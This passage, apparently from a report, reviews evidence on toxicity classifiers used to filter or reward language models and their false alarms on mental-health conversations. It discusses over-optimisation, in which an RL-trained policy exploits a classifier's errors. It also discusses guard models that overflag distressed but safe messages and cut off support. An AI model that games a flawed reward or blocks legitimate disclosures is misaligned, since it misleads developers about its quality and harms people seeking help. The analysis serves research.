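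A model given the context may still not use it. GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, often labelled answers like the one about the key as safe. The Llama classifiers of Cheruvu and colleagues read whole exchanges and caught far more than Perspective did, but they are also much larger models with safety training, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of context. Scoring the same replies with the same Llama model, with and without the user's message, would isolate that effect.

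## What training experiments show

When developers use toxicity scores to filter or train a language model, the classifier's errors can end up in the model's text. To measure this, researchers need a judge other than that classifier, preferably a human one. The most complete experiment of this kind dates from 2021 and used a model much smaller than today's. Later studies have tried reinforcement learning and newer models, but few used human judges.

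### Filtering a 1.4-billion-parameter model

Welbl and colleagues trained a language model with 1.4 billion parameters on C4, a large collection of web pages, and tried three ways of making it less toxic. The first was to filter the training data. They scored every document with Perspective and trained new models only on documents that scored below 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05, which left 85%, 57% and 22% of the collection. These thresholds are much stricter than the 0.7 to 0.9 that the researchers consider advisable for moderating comments.

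The second, an output filter, used a BERT classifier trained on the 2019 news comments. It drew up to four continuations of a prompt and returned the first that scored below 0.01, or the lowest-scoring one if none did. The third, Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), used a small toxicity classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it generated text.

For the automatic test, each model wrote 25 short continuations of every prompt, and Perspective scored them. The table gives the share of prompts for which at least one of the 25 scored above 0.5:

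| Model | Toxic prompts | Non-toxic prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.87 | 0.44 |
| Training data below 0.2 | 0.63 | 0.28 |
| Training data below 0.1 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Training data below 0.05 | 0.41 | 0.17 |
| Standard with PPLM | 0.76 | 0.25 |
| Standard with output filter | 0.31 | 0.05 |
| Training data below 0.05, with output filter | 0.08 | 0.01 |

These figures are high because only one of the 25 continuations has to score above 0.5. If every continuation had the same independent chance of doing so, the drop from 0.87 to 0.31 would mean that the share of continuations scoring above 0.5 fell from about 8% to 1.5%.

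The output filter did better than even the strictest data filter, without changing the model's weights. Its result is also less circular because the experiment used different classifiers for filtering and grading, although both were trained on Jigsaw's labels. The data-filter experiments used Perspective for both steps.

### What human raters found

The researchers then gave raters 300 continuations from each model, oversampling high-scoring ones and correcting for this in the averages. At least three people judged whether each continuation added to the toxicity of its prompt. The raters found the filtered models less toxic than the standard one, so the improvement was not limited to Perspective's scores. The researchers note, however, that text can be harmful without being toxic in Jigsaw's sense, such as incorrect medical information.

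The raters disagreed with Perspective mainly about the highest scores. After strong detoxification, most continuations that scored above 0.75 were false positives. With the strictest data filter and the output filter combined, a description of a lemony drink scored 0.89 and an advertisement for double bass and bassoon lessons scored 0.95. Five of the seven published examples contain a harmless word, such as "spiciness" or "spiccato", that begins with the letters of an ethnic slur, and this may have raised their scores.

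Identity terms were another source of false positives. Among the standard model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 4.1% contained the word "gay", compared with 0.7% of all its continuations. For the model with the strictest data filter, 30.2% of the high-scoring continuations contained the word. One of the researchers read 50 of these texts and judged 32% to be false positives, 34% toxic and 34% unclear, so the 30.2% isn't a false-positive rate.

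Filtering also weakened the overall rank correlation between Perspective scores and the raters' judgments, from 0.49 for the standard model to 0.30 with the strictest data filter and 0.17 when the researchers added the output filter. Some decline is expected when few toxic texts remain, because the texts then vary less in actual toxicity. But adding PPLM to both filters brought the correlation back to 0.49, though that setting had only three continuations in the highest score band.

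### Over-optimisation

The false positives left after filtering are an early sign of over-optimisation, which means pushing a measure so hard that it stops tracking what it is meant to measure. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes how a reward score keeps improving during training while actual quality eventually gets worse.

A calculation shows how this can begin. Suppose toxic texts have a true value of 1, harmless texts have a true value of 0, and the classifier adds an error with a standard deviation of 0.1. If a share p of the texts is toxic, the variance of the true values is p(1 − p), while the variance of the error is 0.01 regardless of p.

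| Share of texts that are toxic | Variance from real toxicity | Variance from error | Error's share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.09 | 0.01 | 10% |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 0.01 | 50% |
| 0.1% | 0.001 | 0.01 | 91% |

The classifier is equally accurate in every row, but its errors matter more when toxic text is rare, just as precision falls at low base rates. Here, toxic text becomes rare because training succeeds. At first, the model gains reward mostly by producing less toxic text. Later, most of the remaining differences in reward come from the classifier's mistakes.

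A classifier's random errors largely cancel out over a long training run, but systematic errors, such as slightly higher toxicity scores for harmless texts containing the word "gay", push every update in the same direction.

Welbl and colleagues' experiment supports only the first part of this account. It showed that most of the remaining high scores can be wrong, but not that further filtering made the text more toxic to human readers. The researchers say it is unclear whether pushing the scores lower would help or only worsen the side effects. They also didn't use reinforcement learning, so their results can't show how a policy behaves when training keeps rewarding it for a lower score.

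### What filtering cost the model

Strict data filtering made the model worse at predicting ordinary text. On LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can use the earlier part of a passage to predict a word, accuracy fell from 50.1% to 34.9% with the strictest filter and to 48.5% with the mildest. A model with only 417 million parameters scored 41.9% when trained on unfiltered data. Welbl and colleagues saw no sign that the models had overfitted to the smaller collections. But they don't report a model trained on a random 22% of the documents, so it is hard to say how much of the loss came from removing toxic text and how much from removing text of any kind.

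Raters barely noticed the difference. They found 97% of the most filtered model's continuations comprehensible and 90% consistent with the prompt, compared with 98% and 92% for the standard model. A developer who checks only short samples could easily miss the damage.

The researchers also measured each model's loss, which is higher when the model gives real text a lower probability. The strictest filter raised the loss by 7% on the documents least likely to be toxic and by 34% on the most toxic ones. The larger increase is partly what a toxicity filter is meant to produce.

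Filtering also raised loss unevenly across groups. The standard model had almost the same loss on Wikipedia sentences about female actors (3.414) and male actors (3.412), but the filtered models did worse on the sentences about women. Text about Hispanic Americans started with the lowest loss of the four ethnic groups and had the largest increase. The standard model already had a higher loss on tweets in African-American English (5.53) than on tweets in White-aligned English (4.77), and filtering widened the gap.

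The standard model may already have had such gaps, because C4's creators had removed pages containing words from a list of slurs and vulgar terms. Dodge and colleagues linked C4's filtering to a loss of terms for vulnerable groups, according to *What Are They Filtering Out?* (2025), a comparison of ways to filter training data.

### Why a small loss can hide a large bias

Loss works less well as a check on output filters. Suppose that a filter always accepts a low-scoring text and accepts a high-scoring one with a small probability ε. Welbl and colleagues prove that such a filter can raise the loss per token by at most

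−ln(ε) / n

where n is the length of the document in tokens. If ε is one in a hundred million and the document has 500 tokens, the limit is 18.4 / 500, or about 0.04.

A filter could therefore reject practically every text about female actors and still raise the average loss per token on a 500-token text by only 0.04. The rejection adds to the text's total loss only once, and averaging spreads that increase over all the tokens. A large difference in loss between groups is good evidence of bias, but a small one doesn't rule it out. Counting how often the filter rejects harmless text about each group is a more direct check.

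### Dialect

Welbl and colleagues also used tweets in both dialects as prompts. Perspective rated the continuations of African-American English prompts as more toxic. With the standard model, 72% of these prompts had at least one continuation that scored above 0.5, compared with 59% of the White-aligned prompts. With the strictest data filter, the shares were 22% and 14%.

Human raters didn't find this gap. They gave the standard model's continuations an average toxicity of 0.11 for African-American English prompts and 0.10 for White-aligned ones. For the filtered model, the averages were 0.02 and 0.04. With only 100 texts in each group and standard errors of up to 0.04, the raters could have missed a small difference. Still, a developer relying on Perspective would have concluded that the model responded worse to one dialect, which the human ratings don't support.

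Xu, Pathak and colleagues (2021) studied the same problem in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices*, using GPT-2 medium and four methods. All four relied on the 2019 news comments, and none used reinforcement learning. One method continued the model's training on non-toxic comments. PPLM and GeDi steered the model's choice of words, and an output filter kept the least toxic of ten generated continuations.

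The researchers compared dialects using tweets in African-American English and versions of the same tweets in White-aligned English, so the results were unlikely to reflect a difference in subject matter. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the loss per token, which is roughly the number of equally likely options for the next token. PPLM multiplied perplexity by 2.1 on non-toxic tweets in White-aligned English and by 4.3 on non-toxic tweets that mentioned minority identities.

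Stronger detoxification made the gap between dialects much wider. Before any treatment, GPT-2's perplexity was about three times as high on African-American English as on the White-aligned versions. As the researchers turned up the strength of GeDi, it became almost 400 times as high. That figure comes from an extreme setting, but the gap grew with every method they measured this way. (The output filter can't show up in this test, because it leaves the model's probabilities unchanged.)

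Xu and colleagues then asked crowdworkers to compare continuations from the treated models with those from plain GPT-2. The workers judged the text from every method less toxic, but usually also less fluent and less relevant to the prompt. The drop in quality was larger for African-American English prompts, and continuations from every method were more likely to change the subject after them. The size of the effect is uncertain because there were only 50 prompts per dialect, but its direction matches the perplexity results.

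The researchers trace the bias to the labels. Raters who don't know the dialect may mistake it for rudeness, and words for minorities are common in toxic comments because so much online abuse targets them. Part of the general drop in quality probably occurred because the methods learned from news comments but were tested on tweets. *Rejected Dialects* (2025) reports biases against African American Language in reward models, which developers train to predict human preferences, so newer rewards may have a similar fault.

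### Reinforcement learning judged by people

*Quark* (Lu, Welleck and colleagues, 2022) provides the clearest evidence that a toxicity reward can work. The researchers used Perspective as the reward for GPT-2 large and had people compare the results. The model writes continuations, and a program sorts them by score into five groups, each with its own tag. The model then learns to write text that fits each tag, with a KL penalty for drifting from its starting point. After training, the researchers ask only for text with the best tag. They also trained a model with PPO and the same reward.

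On 10,000 non-toxic prompts, Quark reduced the chance that at least one of 25 continuations was toxic, according to Perspective, from 52% to 3.5%, and PPO reduced it to 4.4%. People saw a much smaller difference when they compared Quark's text with the original model's. They found Quark's less toxic in 21% of pairs and more toxic in 7%, with no clear winner in the other 72%. The two measures aren't directly comparable, because the first depends on the worst of 25 continuations and the second compares single ones. Most of the original model's continuations were probably harmless already, so people had little toxicity to notice.

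People also preferred Quark's text to the original model's for both relevance and fluency, by a small margin. This suggests that a toxicity reward doesn't always ruin a model's writing. But the experiment didn't separate the ratings by dialect or identity, so it can't show whether the model had learned to avoid particular groups.

It also offers a small test of over-optimisation. Quark had a better Perspective score than PPO on these prompts, but people found each less toxic equally often, in 12% of pairs. One would expect this if the last gains in score did little to make the text less toxic to readers. On prompts for writing stories, though, a lower score still went with text that people found less toxic. Quark's toxicity rate was 1.8% and PPO's was 4.8%, and people judged Quark less toxic in 15% of pairs and PPO in 8%.

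### A reward trained to reduce identity bias

If biased labels cause the harm, a less biased classifier should reduce it. Faal and Schmitt (2022), in *Reward Modeling for Mitigating Toxicity in Transformer-Based Language Models*, tried this with a method called Reinforce-Detoxify. They trained a BERT classifier on the 2019 news comments to do six tasks at once: detect toxicity, name its type, and recognise mentions of gender, religion, race and sexual orientation. Learning to recognise identities is meant to make the classifier less likely to mistake them for toxicity. The first two rounds of training left out the main toxicity task.

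They then used its toxicity score as the PPO reward for the smallest version of GPT-2, with 124 million parameters. On toxic prompts, the chance that at least one of 20 continuations was toxic fell from 70% to 4%, according to Perspective. They also used prompts about particular groups, taken from Wikipedia:

| Subject of the prompt | Toxicity before | Toxicity after | Perplexity before | Perplexity after |
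|---|---|---|---|---|
| Women | 52% | 2.2% | 71 | 78 |
| Men | 43% | 2.0% | 73 | 76 |
| African Americans | 45% | 1.8% | 83 | 78 |
| European Americans | 37% | 1.8% | 84 | 83 |
| Asian Americans | 37% | 3.4% | 81 | 79 |
| Latino Americans | 43% | 2.0% | 81 | 74 |
| Religion | 45% | 2.0% | 71 | 95 |

The toxicity scores fell sharply for every group, and the gap between prompts about African Americans and European Americans disappeared. Perplexity stayed roughly the same except on prompts about religion, where it rose by about a third. Faal and Schmitt take this to mean that the trained model's text on religion no longer resembled normal writing.

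The results show that reinforcement learning with such a reward can lower Perspective's scores evenly across groups. It is unclear whether the six-task training was the reason, because there was no second PPO run with an ordinary toxicity classifier as the reward. Perspective was also the only measure of toxicity, so any bias in it carries over into the comparison.

The perplexity figures don't fully resolve the earlier objection either. Xu and colleagues measured how well the treated models predicted tweets written by people, whereas Faal and Schmitt measured how natural the model's own text looked. A model could score well on the second test by changing the subject to something bland whenever a prompt mentioned a minority, which is the behaviour that worried Xu and colleagues. Testing the trained model on human writing about each group, and asking people whether its continuations stayed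 on the subject, would settle the question.

### How far each method can move a model

Filtering and reinforcement learning also differ in how far they can change a model's output. An output filter that draws four texts can make any text at most four times as likely, because the text has only four chances to appear, so the filter can't make a rare text common. It can, however, almost eliminate texts that score high.

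Reinforcement learning has no such limit. Faal and Schmitt adjusted their KL penalty to aim for a divergence of 18 nats (KL units based on the natural log). At that divergence, a typical continuation from the trained model is e^18, or about 66 million, times as likely as it was under the original model. Over 20 tokens, this is a factor of about 2.5 per token. A policy allowed to move this far can learn to write text that the original model almost never produced, including text that scores well only because of a flaw in the classifier.

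Reinforcement learning isn't worse in every case. Wahi (2026), in *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task*, compares over-optimisation through training, selection among outputs and prompt changes, and argues that these methods can't be ranked by risk according to their distance from the starting model. The behaviour each method favours also depends on which texts the classifier scores wrongly. If the classifier wrongly passes a kind of text that the model already writes often, a filter will let it through just as readily. If it wrongly passes a very rare kind, reinforcement learning is more likely to find it.

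The reinforcement learning experiments offer only hints of over-optimisation. The perplexity of Faal and Schmitt's model rose on religion, and Villate-Castillo and colleagues' chatbot began to repeat a stock reply when they trained it for longer. A direct test would have people rate the text at several points in a training run to see whether their ratings stop improving while the reward keeps rising.

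Meng, Mehrabi and colleagues (2024) compared the two approaches on larger models in *Attribute Controlled Fine-tuning for Large Language Models*. They fine-tuned Llama-7B on a mixture of general text and ToxiGen, a collection that includes prejudiced statements about minorities. Removing the toxic examples from this mixture lowered the share of toxic outputs only slightly, from 23.0% for the original model to 21.9%, while reinforcement learning lowered it to 15.2%. For Falcon-7B, the share was 14.0% for the original model, 13.6% with filtering and 9.8% with reinforcement learning.

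This seems to contradict Welbl and colleagues' success with data filtering, but the two studies filtered at different stages. Welbl and colleagues removed toxic documents before any training, while Meng and colleagues removed toxic examples only from the fine-tuning data, after Llama had learned from a huge amount of other text. Filtering the fine-tuning data doesn't undo what the model learned earlier, whereas a reward actively discourages toxic output.

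Reinforcement learning lowered Llama's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, slightly more than filtering did (from 35.1 to 33.6, compared with 34.6 for filtering). The ToxiGen classifier both supplied the reward and graded the results, so the toxicity figures for reinforcement learning may make the model look less toxic than it is. A larger language model, used to judge quality, rated the original Llama's text above the reinforcement-trained model's in 55% of comparisons.

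### Newer experiments on training data

Later work has questioned whether developers should remove toxic text from the training data at all. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained versions of Olmo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters. They kept the amount of clean text from C4 constant and added posts from the forum 4chan, up to a quarter of the total. They then applied several common treatments and had Perspective score the continuations from 0 to 100:

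| Treatment after the first training | No 4chan text | 10% 4chan text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.2 | 46.1 |
| Fine-tuning on example answers | 28.0 | 25.8 |
| Direct Preference Optimization | 29.7 | 13.0 |
| Weak steering of the model's internal state | 24.8 | 20.1 |

Without further treatment, the model that had seen 4chan was more toxic, which agrees with Welbl and colleagues' results. After treatment, it was less toxic than the model that had not. The difference was largest for Direct Preference Optimization, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse answers. The researchers argue that a model with more examples of toxicity represents it more distinctly, so later training can suppress it with less effect on everything else. The benefit levelled off or shrank once 4chan text exceeded 10% of the training data.

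This result changes the case for data filtering, since almost every chatbot goes through such later training. It is weaker evidence about filtering by score, because the researchers added a whole forum of mostly abusive posts, whereas a threshold of 0.05 also removes much harmless writing. Perspective was again the only measure of toxicity, and the models were small.

*Deep Ignorance* (2025) studied filtering dangerous biological knowledge from training data. It found that filtering can keep a model from learning hazardous science, even when someone later tampers with the model, but doesn't seem to give durable protection against toxicity. It cites a suggestion by Maini and colleagues that a model sometimes has to understand harmful behaviour to resist it. A support chatbot is a plausible example, because it has to recognise abuse when a user describes it.

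### Recent reinforcement learning runs

Researchers still train models on toxicity rewards, sometimes only to test a training method. *RL-IF* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) used PPO and a ready-made toxicity classifier to train GPT-Neo 2.7B, one of the models from the Hugging Face recipe. Its method estimates how each training sample will affect later rounds, then repeats the training without the samples that seem to do harm. On average, it reduced toxicity more than three times as fast as standard training.

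The method rates a sample by its effect on the expected reward, so it can't detect the classifier's mistakes. Faster training on a flawed reward could make the model learn the same flaws sooner. The experiment didn't test for this, since its measure of success was also a toxicity score.

Yu and colleagues also relied on automatic grades for their rewriting system. The best direct evidence that people find a model's text less toxic after it is trained with reinforcement learning on Perspective's scores still comes from Lu and colleagues' 2022 comparisons, which used a model that was already old at the time.

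## What annotated mental-health conversations show: false alarms

People in distress swear, call themselves names, talk about dying and repeat what others have said to them. Toxicity classifiers treat the same words as signs of abuse because they often are in comment sections. It is hard to say how many false alarms this causes. A 2023 study compares Perspective's flags on peer-support text with human labels, but no published study seems to have tested Perspective or Detoxify on therapy transcripts, patients' messages or clinical notes. The rest of the evidence comes from related classifiers and similar kinds of text.

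### Why distress looks toxic

Swearing is the most obvious trigger for false alarms. In an early press test of Perspective, reposted by the AI Incident Database, "This is awesome" scored 3%, and the same sentence with a swear word added scored 98%. Jigsaw has since retrained the model, but Unitary still warns that Detoxify reacts to swearing in the same way. People in support chats may swear about anything. *The Effect of Moderation on Online Mental Health Conversations* (Wadden, August and colleagues, 2020) quotes a user who wrote, "After all the sh*t, I still forgive them."

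Other users in those chats wrote "My job is killing me right now" and "I wish I could die". The first is an ordinary complaint and the second a sign of serious distress, but neither is abusive. Classifiers may not distinguish complaints or distress from abuse. *Toxicity of the Commons* (2024), a study of training data for language models, found that existing toxicity classifiers were very sensitive to words for violence but not to style or context, with one passage of literary prose scoring 0.99.

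Someone who writes "I'm a worthless idiot" uses the words of an insult, and only the pronoun shows that the target is the writer. Pachinger and colleagues found a few self-insults like this among the Wikipedia comments on which annotators disagreed. Accounts of conflict and abuse cause a similar problem because the speaker has to describe what happened. *AI Content Moderation in Therapy Conversations* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from a counselling session that a moderation system flagged. The client explains their anger to the therapist by saying "my idiot sister got in the way, so I pushed her".

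*Linguistically Differentiating Acts and Recalls of Racial Microaggressions on Social Media* (2024) separates committing a racial slight from recalling one. It argues that moderation based on scores like Perspective's has difficulty telling the two apart and therefore often penalises the people it should protect. The same problem would affect someone who quotes an abusive partner.

Strong feeling may sometimes cause a false alarm without any of these cues. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested a classifier on 4,000 news comments from Civil Comments and counted 196 correct flags and 118 false positives. It describes the false positives as political or emotionally expressive comments with no harassment, but doesn't report how many there were of each kind.

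The score is also a poor guide to which texts about mental illness are hostile. In *Automatic Evaluation of Mental Health Stigma in Online Communication* (2026), a toxicity classifier separated stigmatising texts from others with an AUC of only 0.60. This means that if a stigmatising text is paired at random with one without stigma, the classifier gives the higher score to the text without stigma about two times in five.

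### Perspective on 3,081 peer replies

*The uncivil empathy* (Chen, Lau and Frermann, 2023) comes closest to a direct test. It used EPITOME, a collection of posts from 55 mental-health forums on Reddit, each paired with another user's reply. Annotators had already rated the 3,081 replies for three kinds of empathy: expressing warmth or concern, showing understanding of the person's feelings, and asking about feelings not mentioned in the post. The study counted a reply as empathetic if it showed any of the three, even weakly, and 2,381 replies did.

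The researchers then sent each reply, without the post it answered, to Perspective and to OpenAI's moderation API, which screens for harmful content such as encouragement of self-harm. A reply counted as flagged if it scored above 0.5 in any of a service's categories.

At least one service flagged 423 of the 2,381 empathetic replies, or 17.8%. The figure means little without a comparison, which the paper's counts make possible:

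| Flagged by | Empathetic replies (2,381) | Other replies (700) |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective | 288 (12.1%) | 91 (13.0%) |
| OpenAI | 203 (8.5%) | 45 (6.4%) |
| Either service | 423 (17.8%) | 109 (15.6%) |

Perspective flagged the empathetic replies slightly less often than the others, but the gap of 0.9 percentage points is smaller than its standard error of about 1.4. OpenAI flagged the empathetic replies more often, by close to two standard errors, so that difference may be real. It accounts for the higher combined rate among empathetic replies.

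Perspective's flags therefore carried almost no information about empathy. Removing all 379 flagged replies would raise the share of empathetic replies from 77.3% to 77.5%.

The two services mostly flagged different replies, with only 95 in common, and they did so for different reasons. Perspective mostly flagged swearing. It gave 315 replies a high score for profanity and 294 a high score for toxicity, but only 61 for insult and 35 for threat. OpenAI's most common categories were self-harm (133 replies) and intent to self-harm (124), followed by harassment (45).

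EPITOME's definition of empathy may explain why OpenAI's classifier flagged the empathetic replies more often. Annotators counted a description of a similar experience as a strong sign of understanding. A peer who writes that they have also wanted to die would get a high empathy rating, and could easily trigger a self-harm flag too. The correlations fit this explanation, since ratings for understanding rose slightly with most of the toxicity and harm labels, while ratings for the other two kinds of empathy fell slightly with some of them.

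Developers who use Perspective as a reward usually take only the toxicity score, which was above 0.5 for 9.5% of all the replies. The paper doesn't give counts for other thresholds, but a filter with a higher one, such as the 0.7 that Lin and colleagues used for chatbot prompts, would stop fewer replies.

### Whether the flags were mistakes

Not all 423 flagged replies were false alarms. The paper's first author read 50 of them, chosen for their high empathy ratings, and judged 88% empathetic, 74% toxic and 26% helpful. A reply counted as helpful if it was intended to improve the person's situation or mood, or had the potential to.

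One example is a reply to someone who felt overwhelmed and didn't know why: "I feel like shit too everyday. I just wanna fade away." The writer shares the person's feelings, but no developer would want a support chatbot to send this. Blocking it would be correct, but the swear word would be a poor reason to block it.

Other judgments are easier to dispute. Someone who had panic attacks when walking down the street got the reply, "sorry man. If people judge you for it then FUCK THEM". The annotator marked it as empathetic, toxic and unhelpful. The reply offers no advice, but its anger is directed at people who might judge the person, and another reader could reasonably call it supportive.

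In another case, a suicidal person called themselves "a shitty excuse of a human being". A peer asked, "What makes you think you're a shitty human being?", and then gently questioned the belief. The annotator judged this reply both helpful and toxic. The swear word came from the person's own post, which neither service saw.

The figure of 74% is partly due to a definition of "toxic" much broader than Jigsaw's. For this reading, the term covered rude and offensive language, promotion of self-harm, sexual content and graphic violence. The published breakdown implies that 8 of the 50 replies were both toxic and helpful, and 5 were helpful without being toxic. Blocking all 50 would therefore have stopped 37 unhelpful replies and 13 helpful ones.

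Those proportions may not hold for the other flagged replies, because only one person read the sample and it was skewed towards high empathy. More importantly, nobody rated a matching sample of unflagged replies for helpfulness. Most peer replies on Reddit may be unhelpful, and if so, flags would be of little use in deciding which ones to block.

Chen and colleagues also checked 50 flagged and 50 unflagged replies by hand. They found 13 errors, 12 of them false positives. The resulting accuracy of 87% needs reweighting because half the sample was flagged. Ten of the false positives came from OpenAI's self-harm categories and two from swearing. Many errors involved long replies with mixed purposes, such as one in which the writer described their own suicidal thoughts and then argued against suicide.

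Perspective had only two false positives for swearing, but they were counted under a lenient standard. The researchers had asked ChatGPT to merge the definitions of all the categories, including profanity, into one. An annotator who followed that definition could count a kind reply with a swear word as correctly flagged.

The study covers one dataset of replies by ordinary Reddit users, who probably swear more than a commercial chatbot, so Perspective's 12.1% is better read as a warning about informal support than as an estimate for chatbots.

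### Toxicity scores in live support chats

Wadden and colleagues applied Google's open TensorFlow toxicity model, which has the same seven labels as Jigsaw's 2019 news comments, to a much larger collection of messages. The messages came from two mobile apps by the same developers, where people with similar problems talked in small groups. The first app had no moderators, and 183,570 messages came from it. The other 14,985 came from the second app, where a paid psychology student moderated every chat.

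The model labelled 5.2% of users' messages as toxic in the unmoderated chats and 1.0% in the moderated ones. The researchers concluded that moderation keeps conversations civil. They didn't check the flags by hand, so nobody knows how many of the roughly 9,500 messages flagged in the unmoderated chats were abusive. Some surely were, since the chats included direct insults and signs of predatory behaviour.

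Users in the moderated chats expressed sadness and anxiety more openly than users in the unmoderated ones, but the model flagged far fewer of their messages. Even if all of those flags were wrong, the false-positive rate would be only about 1%, so open talk about sadness evidently didn't trigger the model very often. Profanity and sexual language were more common in the unmoderated chats and probably explain most of the difference in flagging.

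Half of the messages had eight tokens or fewer, so the false-alarm rate could be higher for longer text, which has more room for a word that triggers the model. The researchers also excluded the moderators' messages, which would have been the most useful to a developer because the moderators often acted as counsellors, much as a support chatbot would.

### Therapy transcripts and patient messages

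Kim and colleagues used real counselling sessions but tested general moderation systems instead of toxicity classifiers. Their 258 transcripts came from an earlier study of counselling quality, which rated 154 as high quality and 104 as low. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 2% and Google's ShieldGemma 1%, even though clients in therapy often discuss painful subjects.

Meta's Llama Guard 3 flagged 28%. About nine in ten of its flags fell under "Specialized Advice", a category for financial, medical or legal advice that only this system has. Counsellors often make suggestions, so most of the false alarms came from this rule against advice and few from swearing or talk of death.

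The researchers also compared each system's flags with human judgments of which therapist replies were harmful or inappropriate. Llama Guard flagged about a third of the harmful replies and about a third of the acceptable ones, which is hardly better than chance. These figures follow from the published recall and balanced accuracy (the average of recall and the share of acceptable replies that pass). OpenAI's service and ShieldGemma raised few false alarms here but missed more than 90% of the harmful replies.

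For messages that patients send to their doctors, the main difficulty would be the low base rate of toxicity. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that most such messages are neutral and respectful, with occasional incivility, so most flags would probably be wrong. Clinical notes might be harder still, since they record injuries, overdoses and patients' own words as plainly as possible.

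### How the choice of harmless text changes the result

A classifier's false-positive rate depends heavily on the harmless texts in the test. Nelson, Wong and colleagues (2025), in *An AI-Based Behavioral Health Safety Filter and Dataset*, evaluated a crisis detector from the health company Verily, where most of them work. Their first test had 900 simulated crisis messages and 900 harmless ones. OpenAI's moderation service flagged 1 of the harmless messages and missed 523 of the crisis messages. A guard model from NVIDIA flagged 220 harmless messages and missed 217 crisis messages.

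The harmless messages in the first test were about things like appointments, insurance and laboratory results, so they were easy to recognize as harmless. The second test used 794 human-written messages related to mental health, again half of them harmless, and OpenAI's false-positive rate rose from 0.1% to about 10%. If 2% of real messages were crises, about 90% of OpenAI's flags would be correct at the error rates from the first test, but only about 15% at the rates from the second.

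Farinhas, Guerreiro and colleagues (2026) deliberately made the harmless messages in *MindGuard* harder to classify. Ten clinical psychologists played patients in conversations with a chatbot, and three others labelled 1,134 of the patients' messages. They judged 96.3% safe, meaning the messages contained no sign of current danger to anyone. The safe category included accounts of past trauma, symptoms of depression without suicidal thoughts, and metaphors such as "I'm drowning in work".

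The researchers compared guard models at the threshold where each caught 90% of the unsafe messages. The last column applies the published rates to the roughly 1,092 safe messages:

| Model | False-positive rate | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3, 1 billion parameters | 71.3% | 779 |
| Llama Guard 3, 8 billion | 6.6% | 72 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 20 billion | 82.2% | 898 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard, 120 billion | 8.4% | 92 |
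| MindGuard, 8 billion | 3.1% | 34 |

At this threshold each model catches about 38 unsafe messages, so even the best one raises nearly as many false alarms as correct ones. Sword Health ran the test and also makes MindGuard, whose training used the same definitions of "safe" and "unsafe" as the labels. The ranking is also based on only about 42 unsafe messages. But the differences between the two Llama Guards and between the two OpenAI models are too large to be due to chance. Two models that follow the same written policy can differ tenfold in how often they flag distressed but safe messages as unsafe.

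*Sensitive Content Classification in Social Media* (Antypas, Sen and colleagues, 2024) reports a comparable test of Perspective, but the results are hard to interpret. The test used 8,000 tweets collected with keywords for subjects such as profanity, drugs and self-harm, and annotators found about half harmless. "Depression", "mental" and "triggering" were among the words most typical of the harmless tweets. Perspective's F1 for recognising harmless tweets was 0.44, compared with 0.76 for OpenAI's service. Labelling every tweet harmless would have scored about 0.68.

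Taken alone, this number suggests that Perspective raises very many false alarms on such text. However, the paper also reports an average F1 of 0.70 for Perspective when sorting tweets into sensitive and harmless, and the two numbers can't come from the same set of decisions. The paper may have combined Perspective's twelve categories differently for each.

### Degrees of suicide risk

A yes-or-no flag is of limited use on a crisis forum, where nearly every post concerns suicide. *Beyond the Flag* (Krishnan, Ahn and Kim, 2026) reports a test on 516 posts from Reddit's r/SuicideWatch. A psychiatrist had sorted the posts into four levels: mentions of suicide without personal risk, passive thoughts such as wishing not to exist, active thoughts with signs of planning, and a past or imminent attempt.

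The researchers converted the self-harm scores from OpenAI's moderation API into the same four levels. Unlike the Jigsaw-trained classifiers, the API has self-harm categories. It separated the two lower levels from the two higher ones well, with an F1 of 0.860, but calling every post high-risk would have scored 0.79 because about 65% of the posts belonged to the higher levels.

It did much worse at telling the four levels apart, with a macro F1 (the plain average of the F1 for each level) of 0.395. Its main error was overrating severity. It placed 69 of the 123 posts with signs of planning in the highest category, along with 21 of the 54 posts with passive thoughts. Claude Haiku 4.5, an Anthropic language model, reached a macro F1 of 0.562 with a prompt that included the psychiatrist's clinical criteria for each level.

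The same psychiatrist wrote the definitions, the prompt and the labels, which favours the prompted model. As a partial check, two other psychiatrists relabelled 20 posts and never differed from each other or from the first by more than one level. The comparison changes both the model and the instructions, so it can't show how much the clinical wording contributed. Krishnan and colleagues point out that a run with a plain prompt would help settle this.

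They also caution that 0.860 doesn't measure how well the service detects suicidal posts, because the collection contains no ordinary text. On a second set of 405 short statements written by a clinician, the corresponding F1 fell to between 0.40 and 0.43, because the service rated too many of the milder statements as severe.

Overreacting can also harm the person. The researchers mention needless involuntary evaluations, calls to emergency contacts and the loss of a place where someone felt safe enough to talk, any of which can discourage people from seeking help again. A Jigsaw-trained score has no scale for grading danger to the writer.

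### What a false alarm does as a filter

When a filter wrongly rejects a chatbot's reply, little is lost if the next draft is just as good. More is lost when only vague drafts pass, or when a person shares something they found hard to say and gets a stock message with a helpline number. Used as a filter, Perspective would have withheld about one in eight of the empathetic peer replies on Reddit.

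A filter on the user's messages can do more damage because it blocks the disclosure itself. Farinhas and colleagues argue that a coding assistant can safely refuse to write malicious software, but that shutting down a mental-health support conversation can be a safety failure because it cuts off help and can reinforce shame and silence. *Problematizing content moderation by social media platforms* similarly cites research in which moderation of self-harm discussions may have silenced supportive talk and made help harder to reach.

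### What a false alarm does as a reward

When the classifier's score is used as a reward, the same mistake changes how the model writes. A model could ask the peer's question, "What makes you think you're a shitty human being?", or it could ask, "What makes you think that about yourself?" Suppose the first question has a toxicity score of 0.65 and the second 0.05. With the same reward and drift penalty as in the example of the grieving person, the ideal policy multiplies the odds of asking the second question rather than the first by about 20.

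No threshold protects the first question. A filter set at 0.7 would let it through, but training still makes it rarer.

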